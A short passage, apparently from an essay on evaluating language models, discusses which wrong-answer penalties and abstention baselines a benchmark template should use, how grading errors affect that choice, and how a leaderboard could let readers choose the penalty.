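Much of the template should be uncontroversial, including the counts, intervals and always-abstain baseline, but researchers disagree about which penalties to use. Jurayj and colleagues use 0, 1 and 20, while Kalai and colleagues use 0, 1, 3 and 9 in their experiment. Given the effect of grading errors, a benchmark with automatic grading probably shouldn't use 20 unless people have checked the results. Researchers also disagree about whether to state the penalty at all, since users rarely do. A row with no stated penalty, scored at the same values of λ, would show how the model behaves in ordinary use.

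The headline number is the hardest to agree on. An average over penalties depends on their weights, and a score at a single penalty best serves users whose stakes match it. A leaderboard could avoid both problems by letting readers set λ and the penalty for abstaining, then sorting the models accordingly.
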